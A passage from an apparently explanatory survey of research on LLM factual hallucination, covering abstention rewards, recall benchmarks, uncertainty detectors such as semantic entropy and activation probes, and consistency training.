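$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, for relations absent from the fine-tuning data. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places could therefore, for example, make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

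Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned to generate answers without support from what it already knew. Their main experiment can't fully separate this from forgetting, because the model answered every question before and after the damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which offers some support for a spillover effect.

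In a more direct test, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The table gives shares of all test questions, calculated from the paper's figures for how many questions the model answered and how many of those answers were right.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
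|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer, best stopping point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| The right answer, 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know", best stopping point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best stopping point, the change removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 right ones per hundred questions. So the model abstained mostly where it would have been wrong, even on questions outside its training set. This shows that the training answers influence whether a model guesses, at least for one model and short factual questions.

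### Recall and abstention in recent models

Benchmarks of recall have become harder as models have improved. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, with 4,326 questions on which GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50%. The set had flaws, including some wrong answers in the key and 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, removed near-duplicates, checked the answers against conflicting sources and kept 1,000 difficult questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.6, without access to search. (Haas and colleagues also work at Google.)

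That score is an F1 that combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct. Models with similar scores can still differ widely in how much they guess. Suppose one model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right. Its two figures are 45% and 75%, so it scores 56.3. Another attempts all 100 and gets 56 right, so it scores 56. The second model gives 44 wrong answers, while the first gives only 15.

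*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy and guessing separately. Its 6,000 questions cover specialized topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools and are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model failed to answer fully correctly. It is the share of these that the model answered wrongly, rather than abstaining or giving a partly correct answer, so a rate of 81% doesn't mean that 81% of all answers are false. The table converts the published figures into approximate shares of all questions.

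| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained or partly right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the fewest wrong answers in the table, but also by far the fewest right ones. The benchmark's overall index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of $t = 0.5$ in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth.

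These scores are low partly because Jackson and colleagues filtered the questions to be hard for leading models. The scores date from November 2025, and the developers of all four models have since released stronger ones. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, has updated it to version 1.1 and still reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test without search, but bases its questions on what many users want to know and requires Wikipedia to support every answer. Models are therefore more likely to have encountered these facts in pretraining, so a wrong answer suggests failed recall more than a fact the model never learned.

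### Rewarding "I don't know"

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applies Kalai and colleagues' idea about incentives to training. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable $r$ for "I don't know". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is higher than $r$ when $p > (1+r)/2$. With $r = 0.3$, the threshold is 65%. With $r = -0.5$, it is 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options.

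They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The results for Qwen3 4B were:

| Qwen3 4B | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, option to abstain | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| $r = -0.5$ | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| $r = -0.25$ | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| $r = 0$ | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| $r = 0.3$ | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

Raising the reward for abstaining made the model abstain more, so incentives affect guessing. With a reward of $r = 0.3$, wrong and right answers both fell by 17 points compared with the untrained model. Abstaining at random would have lowered right answers by about 41 points for the same reduction in errors. With $r = 0$, however, the model lost almost 10 points of accuracy without giving noticeably fewer wrong answers. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean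 little.

A reward for abstaining can make one model more careful but lead a weaker one to abstain on every question, as the smaller model, Granite 3.3 2B, did when $r$ was 0.3. It had been right less than half the time before training, so answering every question would have earned slightly less than zero on average, while "I don't know" always earned 0.3.

Open-ended mathematics problems had the opposite difficulty. Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Training with $r = -0.25$ raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain before reinforcement learning by replacing a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with $r = -0.5$, it was right on 35% of the problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%.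 They count this as a success because the untrained model was wrong on 54%. The version that never abstained was wrong on 34%, so the model taught to abstain gave 8 fewer wrong answers per hundred problems than that version, but also 31 fewer right ones.

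## Detecting what a model knows from repeated answers and internal activations

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different answers about Kalai's birthday, a sign of guessing that a reader can notice without knowing the correct date. Several methods for detecting hallucinations check for this kind of disagreement, so they don't need an answer key. Others prompt the model to rate its confidence or examine its internal activations.

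### Disagreement between answers

Comparing answers word for word would exaggerate the disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Here it is 0.94 if all three answers count as different, but only 0.33 if the first two count as one. Kuhn and colleagues call the second figure semantic entropy. The calculation has three steps:

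1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group $c$ to get $p_c$, and compute the entropy over the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version for models that don't reveal their probabilities. It takes $p_c$ to be the share of samples that fall into group $c$. Suppose a model answers ten times where Marta Velden died, and seven answers mean Ghent while three mean Antwerp. The semantic entropy is

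$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they named ten different cities. If each answer had its own wording and the tester counted wordings instead of meanings, it would also be 2.30, although the model named only two cities.

A useful detector gives wrong answers a higher entropy than right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT and ten samples per question, Kuhn and colleagues obtained 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, the samples contained 3.89 different meanings on average when the model was wrong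 and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the benefit on TriviaQA came from grouping the samples by meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over wordings. The method sometimes fails to group answers correctly. Llama 2 correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1998, but the method flagged the answer because some samples gave only the year and others the exact day, which it counted as different meanings.

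Farquhar and colleagues try to detect "confabulations", their word for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might correctly answer "KRAS G12C" in one sample and then answer "KRAS G12D" in the next. They don't claim to detect misconceptions that a model has learned from its training text, which it may repeat in every sample.

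### Checking whole passages

Semantic entropy suits questions with one short answer. If a model writes two biographies of the same person, one might discuss their family and the other their career, which would look like disagreement even if both were true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy of the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

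*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) looks for false statements by comparing a model's repeated answers. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. The method scores each sentence in the original passage by how poorly the other versions support it. Human annotators rated 73% of the 1,908 original sentences as at least partly false.

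Manakul and colleagues compared five ways to calculate the score. One has a language model judge whether each version supports the sentence, scores each yes as 0 and each no as 1, and averages the results. Another uses a classifier that detects contradictions. A third looks for a similar sentence in each version, a fourth compares answers to multiple-choice questions about the sentence, and the fifth finds the word in the sentence that occurs least often in the other versions.

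The first two columns of results below give each method's average precision down its ranking of sentences, in percent. Random ranking scores 73.0 at finding false sentences because 73.0% of the sentences are false. The last column gives the correlation with human ratings of whole passages.

| Method | False sentences | True sentences | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
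| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3's least probable token | 87.5 | 50.5 | 0.58 |
| Similar sentences | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Language model as judge | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

The two methods that compare meaning did best, although the judge needs a separate query for every sentence and version. Using 4 versions instead of 20 lowered the judge's correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. When Manakul and colleagues gave the judge the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article instead of GPT-3's other versions, the correlation rose to 0.86. Disagreements among GPT-3's versions therefore contained much of the information an outside source would have provided, at least on passages where most sentences contained errors.

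### Asking the model whether it knows

Disagreement between answers is an indirect sign of uncertainty. A model's own probabilities may be a simpler one, if they are well calibrated. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported much better calibration in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters when the models chose among lettered answers. However, replacing one of the answers with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration considerably worse.

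Kadavath and colleagues then tested whether models could assess their own answers. In their P(True) method, they had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true". Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved the calibration, and for short answers, including five of the model's other attempts at the question also helped. On tasks from trivia to programming, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers in general.

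Their other measure, P(IK), for "I know", estimates whether the model can answer a question before it proposes an answer. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 of them were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They fine-tuned the model with an added output that predicts the label. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model. They trained the second version on the first four tasks but not on the mathematics problems in the last row.

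| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The version trained only on trivia did better than chance on every other task, but its calibration there was often poor. On the story passages, it predicted that it would fail on almost every question. AUROC can still be high in such cases because it depends only on how the scores rank the questions. A model that gave itself a 10% chance of success on every question it could answer and 5% on all the others would have a perfect AUROC and very poor calibration.

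P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than what this particular model knows. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of similar ability on different text. Each was only slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of the score.

Later comparisons of P(True) with other detectors have mostly measured AUROC rather than calibration. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy, but it improved with model size and might catch up in more capable models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback worsened the calibration of Anthropic's 2022 models, as it did GPT-4's. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this in Anthropic's models by dividing the scores that go into the softmax by 2.5, which makes the probabilities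 more even. They warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that this kind of adjustment can't fix.

### Errors that never vary

Methods based on disagreement can't detect an error that a model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They took each model's most probable answer and 15 random samples. If the answer was wrong and all 16 responses had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. The wording of the question stays the same throughout, unlike in a paraphrase test.

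Nine models, from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, answered trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models grow.

Tan and colleagues also compared detectors on the two kinds of error, using equal numbers of each and the same right answers for both. One detector was an activation probe, a small classifier they trained on the model's activations to predict whether an answer is right. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

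| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Activation probe, trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Activation probe, trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free method on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones. Its poor result on self-consistent errors nearly follows from the definition, because when all samples agree, the entropy is close to zero and few correct answers can score lower. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because a model can, in principle, give a low P(True) to an answer that it always repeats. Their scores also fell on self-consistent errors, but the activation probes stayed well above chance.

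A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer to only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made such errors. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers to another, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of the first model's probe. For probes trained on the other set of questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.79–0.88.

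Using a second model to check the first model's answers is useful for catching errors, but it isn't evidence about what the first model knows. When a model with 72 billion parameters checked the answers of one with 7 billion, the best combination of signals gave the smaller model's activations no weight.

### Looking for truth without labels

Training a supervised probe requires examples labelled true or false. No labels exist for questions that nobody can answer, and the labels that do exist record what people believe, which may differ from what the model has learned. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for a property of truth that a probe could use without labels. They chose consistency under negation, meaning that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Models' answers often lack this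 consistency, but something inside the network might have it.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Did Marta Velden die in Ghent? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". The model processes both, and the researchers record its activations at the last token, which form a long list of numbers $\phi(x)$ for each text $x$. The most obvious difference between the two lists is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the method subtracts the average over all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. The probe then computes

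$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ stands for the adjusted activations, $\theta$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $x^+$ is the "Yes" text and $x^-$ the "No" text, training minimizes the average of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving one half, which the second term prevents.

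| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. The method can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it cannot determine which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning the answers and kept the better one, and they outlined a way to choose between them without labels.

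They tested six models on ten tasks, including answering factual questions and judging whether film reviews were positive. On average, the search was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. These averages leave out one model that had trained on most of the tasks. The search's accuracy also varied about half as much between prompts as the accuracy of the models' answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the search missed.

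The more important test was whether the search works when a model's answers are false. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, because a model trained to continue text might imitate the errors. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The search's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations can retain the right answer when the output changes, though the evidence comes from only one model.

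### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, attacked the assumption that few features other than truth behave consistently under negation. (Sebastian Farquhar also worked on semantic entropy.) Take any feature $h$ that divides questions into two groups, with $h(q)$ equal to 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and let the probe give

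$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is 0, so the second term is also zero. For example, if $h$ is 1 only when a question mentions a banana, a probe that answers "yes" to those questions and "no" to all others has a loss of zero, whatever the right answers are.

The proof shows that such a probe could exist, but not that training would find it. For that to happen, the model's activations would have to contain the feature in a form that a simple probe can use, and training would have to produce a probe that detects this feature rather than truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

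In one experiment, researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The search found a probe that separated positive from negative reviews well on the original prompts, but accuracy dropped to 50%, no better than chance, on the altered ones. Many of the 50 probes trained from different random starting points separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly.

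No realistic dataset has such labels, so in another experiment the prompt described Alice, an expert on reviews, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned version of T5, the prompt had to repeat the opinion several times to have this effect. In a third experiment, on sorting texts by topic, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, but almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies.

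The Alice results raise a harder problem than the banana results, because a model has to keep track of what different people believe to predict human text. Alice's opinions, like most people's, obey the negation rule as well as the truth does, since she doesn't consider a review both positive and negative. A consistency test therefore can't tell these opinions apart from what the model itself treats as true. Farquhar and colleagues expect any later method that relies on consistency alone to have the same problem.

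The consistency rule may not have been what made the original method work. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data varies most, has no rule about negation. Yet when applied to the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations, it is about 97–98% as effective as the original search, according to an analysis by Emmons that Farquhar and colleagues cite. Both methods seem to find whichever feature is most prominent once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise describes the method as implicitly assuming that the next most prominent feature is knowledge, which it may not be.

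Burns and colleagues' results still show that activations contain information about right answers, since the labelled probe could not have reached 83.7% accuracy otherwise. Labels also keep a probe from sorting questions by bananas, because such a probe would not match the labels. But labels can't separate truth from a widely shared opinion when the people who write them hold that opinion. Probes trained with labels also lose accuracy on unfamiliar questions. Semantic entropy, which needs no labels, beat a labelled probe in Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 tests even when the probe had been trained on the same kind of question.

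### Answers that a model never gives

If activations contain more knowledge than the outputs show, sampling more answers may not reveal the rest. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares the knowledge a model encodes internally with the knowledge it expresses, using one definition of knowledge for both. The tested models consistently encoded more than they expressed, by varying amounts. In extreme cases, the internal measure indicated perfect knowledge of an answer, yet the model was very unlikely to produce that answer even once in repeated sampling.

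Such cases limit every method that compares samples. Ten answers that all name Antwerp look the same whether the model has stored nothing about Velden or has stored Ghent but never produces it. Such cases also limit how much accuracy can improve by sampling many answers and picking the best, because the right one may not be among them. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that two recent models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, failed to recall many facts they had encoded, although the study measured encoding through prompts rather than activations.

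### The choice between answering and abstaining

A model can also answer a question despite having information that it is unanswerable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two kinds of earlier evidence. Some researchers have trained probes to detect unanswerable questions from a model's activations, and changed whether the model abstains by pushing its activations in the direction the probe found. Others have identified circuits, groups of components that work together, that recognize whether a name belongs to a known entity. When these circuits misfire, the model hallucinates. For example, if a circuit treated the name Marta Velden as familiar, the model might supply a birthday it had never learned.

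Nguyen and colleagues investigated which components determine whether a model answers or abstains. They measured the decision just before the model produces its first word. First words that begin a response such as "I don't know" or "Unsure" count as abstaining, and all others count as answering. The margin $\Delta$ is the highest score of any answering word minus the highest score of any abstaining word. A positive margin favours answering, and the margin's sign matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases.

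Ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were tested on questions that have no definite answer or whose answer is missing from the accompanying text. The margin was usually lower for these unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.811. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models answered them.

In these networks, each component adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the word scores. The margin is therefore approximately a sum,

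$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the contribution of component $k$ and $\kappa$ collects a few fixed terms. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one, which could reduce its output to zero. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates, and in a separate run to close them all. Gates that resisted the pressure marked the important components, typically about 5% of the total. Those that promote answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstaining. On this account, the model builds up a tendency to answer, and the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

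Two interventions tested this account. As expected, removing the components that promote abstaining changed more decisions from abstaining to answering (17.1%) than from answering to abstaining (7.8%). But removing the components that promote answering also changed more decisions to answering (31.7%) than to abstaining (3.4%), the opposite of what their name suggests. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components carry most of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing them lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of other components at random.

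Amplifying the components gave a clearer result. When those that promote abstaining were amplified by up to a factor of three, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but abstained on more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Amplifying the components that promote answering had the reverse effect. At much larger factors, amplifying the answering components almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but amplifying the abstaining components never eliminated answers to unanswerable ones.

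These experiments show that a small group of components influences the decision. They provide weaker support for the division into two opposing groups, given what happened when the researchers removed the answering components. Moderate amplification mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, much as moving a confidence threshold would.

Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components' separate contributions to decide when to abstain. It decided correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points above the models themselves, and cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Most of this gain doesn't depend on finding the circuit, though, since HaMI, a detector trained on a model's full activations, averaged about 79% on the same questions. MERA, which steers activations, averaged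 about 61%.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only about 0.53 in this comparison, probably because it measures disagreement between answers, and a model that answers "I don't know" ten times shows none. Testers can use semantic entropy to detect unstable answers, but not to determine whether a question has an answer.

Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions that the model should not answer because no answer exists or the text omits it. They did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, such as one about Marta Velden's birthday, a date that exists but that the model never learned. The same components may also influence whether a model guesses on those questions, but they did not test this.

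## Training models to give the same fact under every wording

Consistency training changes the model itself by rewarding it for giving matching answers to related inputs, whereas semantic entropy and activation probes can only flag an unreliable answer. Elazar and colleagues tried this training on BERT-base in 2021, using paraphrases from their ParaRel dataset. They found that it can make a model more consistent and slightly more accurate, but that it can also make a model far more consistent while removing most of its accuracy.

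### Training BERT on paraphrases

The obvious approach is to penalize BERT whenever its top answers to two paraphrases differ. However, a top answer changes abruptly when one probability overtakes another, and training needs a loss that changes smoothly. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared BERT's full probability distributions over the candidate answers, using a measure called KL divergence:

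$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ and $D(Q \,\|\, P)$ usually differ, they added the two. If $P_i$ is BERT's distribution for wording $i$ of a fact, the consistency loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{i<j} \big[ D(P_i \,\|\, P_j) + D(P_j \,\|\, P_i) \big]$$

Suppose the only candidates for Marta Velden's place of death are Ghent and Antwerp. BERT gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under one wording, and 0.4 and 0.6 under another. The two directions are

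$$0.8 \ln \tfrac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{0.2}{0.6} \approx 0.335 \qquad\qquad 0.4 \ln \tfrac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6 \ln \tfrac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.382$$

so the loss for this pair is about 0.72.

The full loss also includes BERT's original task of restoring masked words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$$

$\lambda$ is the weight of the consistency loss. Elazar and colleagues found that the masked-word task worked better on the ParaRel sentences than on ordinary Wikipedia text.

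They trained on only three relations: a work's original language, the network that first broadcast a program, and what something is named after. They used three more relations to choose the settings and tested on the remaining 25. The table also gives results for versions of the method with one part removed.

| Model (25 unseen relations, %) | Accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy under every wording |
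|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 24.4 | 100.0 | 24.4 |
| BERT-base | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| BERT-base after training | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Without the consistency loss | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Comparing the whole vocabulary | 46.5 | 62.0 | 31.1 |
| Without the masked-word loss | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |

Training BERT on three relations improved all three scores on relations it had not trained on, so it learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. The consistency loss accounted for only part of the improvement. Masked-word training alone on the same sentences raised consistency by 2.7 points, and adding the consistency loss raised it by another 3.1. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in total, and only 0.5 of that came from the consistency loss.

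The benefit also didn't extend to SQuAD, a task where a model finds answers in a passage. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, Elazar and colleagues' more consistent BERT did no better than ordinary BERT on either the original questions or paraphrases of them. This may be because the answer is already in the passage, so stable recall matters less.

### Why agreement can reinforce an error

Without the masked-word loss, BERT became less accurate than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Elazar and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model has learned.

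The consistency loss doesn't prevent a model from giving the same wrong answer under every wording, because the correct answer doesn't appear in the loss. The loss is zero whether BERT assigns Ghent a probability of 0.8 and Antwerp 0.2 under both wordings, or Ghent 0.2 and Antwerp 0.8 under both. A model could also bring the loss to zero for every fact by ignoring the subject and always giving the same distribution over cities.

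Training a model to be consistent can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. The imaginary model gave the right answer, Ghent, under one wording and answered Antwerp under three others. The easiest way for it to become consistent is probably to change Ghent to Antwerp. Its consistency would rise from 50% to 100%, but it would no longer be right under any wording.

The consistency loss doesn't favor correct answers over wrong ones, so another part of the training process has to. Elazar and colleagues also used the masked-word loss, which helped preserve what BERT had learned, and they chose the final model by the share of validation facts it got right under every wording. Choosing the model this way required the correct answers, although the consistency loss didn't.

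### Fine-tuning a model on its own answers

BERT chose from a short list, so comparing two distributions was easy. A chatbot can phrase an answer in countless ways, and many methods for chatbots instead train the model on a selection of its own outputs. Pres and colleagues describe the usual procedure: generate candidate outputs, discard those that violate a consistency rule, and fine-tune the model on the rest. They count two earlier methods as examples.

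Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, compared a model's answers to questions (as a generator) with its judgments of whether given answers are right (as a validator). A model is inconsistent if, for example, it answers "Ghent" and then judges that Ghent is incorrect. They fine-tuned models on the cases in which generator and validator agreed.

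This filter can improve accuracy if the model is better at recognizing right answers than at producing them, because it then removes more wrong answers than right ones. It can't correct errors that the model also accepts as right. For example, if the model wrongly answers "Antwerp" and then accepts that answer, the filter keeps the error as a training example.

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models* (Akyürek et al., 2024) applied the idea to the consequences of a fact. The model first generates statements that follow from or contradict a given statement. For example, it could generate "Marta Velden died in Belgium" from "Marta Velden died in Ghent". The method then looks for the most probable set of statements that don't conflict and fine-tunes the model on that set. BeliefBank and REFLEX also used logical relations to resolve conflicts, but they corrected answers without changing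 the model's parameters.

The accuracy of the starting statement matters a good deal. Training on the consequences of a statement from a reliable source spreads a true fact to questions the source didn't cover, but if the model supplies a false statement, training can spread the error just as efficiently.

### Preferring claims that the model repeats

Preference training gives a model pairs of responses and makes the better one of each pair more probable. Usually people decide which response is better. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023) includes a version that instead uses the consistency of the model's own answers. It turns each claim in a response into a question, samples several answers, and uses the share that agree as a measure of confidence. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly favors responses whose individual claims recur in the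 model's other responses to the same question.

Suppose a model writes two short biographies of Velden. Both state that she died in Antwerp, and the second adds a birthday. When asked about each fact separately ten times, the model answers Antwerp nine times but gives a different birthday each time, so the place of death scores 0.9 and the birthday 0.1. If a draft's score is the average over its claims, the first biography gets 0.9 and the second 0.5, so training favors the one without the invented birthday.

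The model learns to leave out a guess without anyone having to check it, which is an improvement. But the training also favors the false answer, "Antwerp". A draft with the correct answer, Ghent, would score at most 0.1 on that claim. Training for self-agreement can therefore discourage the arbitrary errors that semantic entropy detects, while reinforcing the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found in all their models.

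### Rewarding similar answers to paraphrases

These methods compare several answers to one wording of a question, or answers to questions about one draft. Hamman, Zhu and colleagues (2025) returned to paraphrases in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, working with systems that, like Atlas, retrieve documents before answering. In their tests, the documents retrieved for two paraphrases of a question overlapped by only 27–52% on average.

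Their method, Con-RAG, trains the model that writes the answers but not the search component. For each question, it takes six paraphrases and samples four answers to each. If $o_{ij}$ is the $j$-th answer to paraphrase $i$, with $n$ paraphrases and $g$ answers to each, the reward for that answer is

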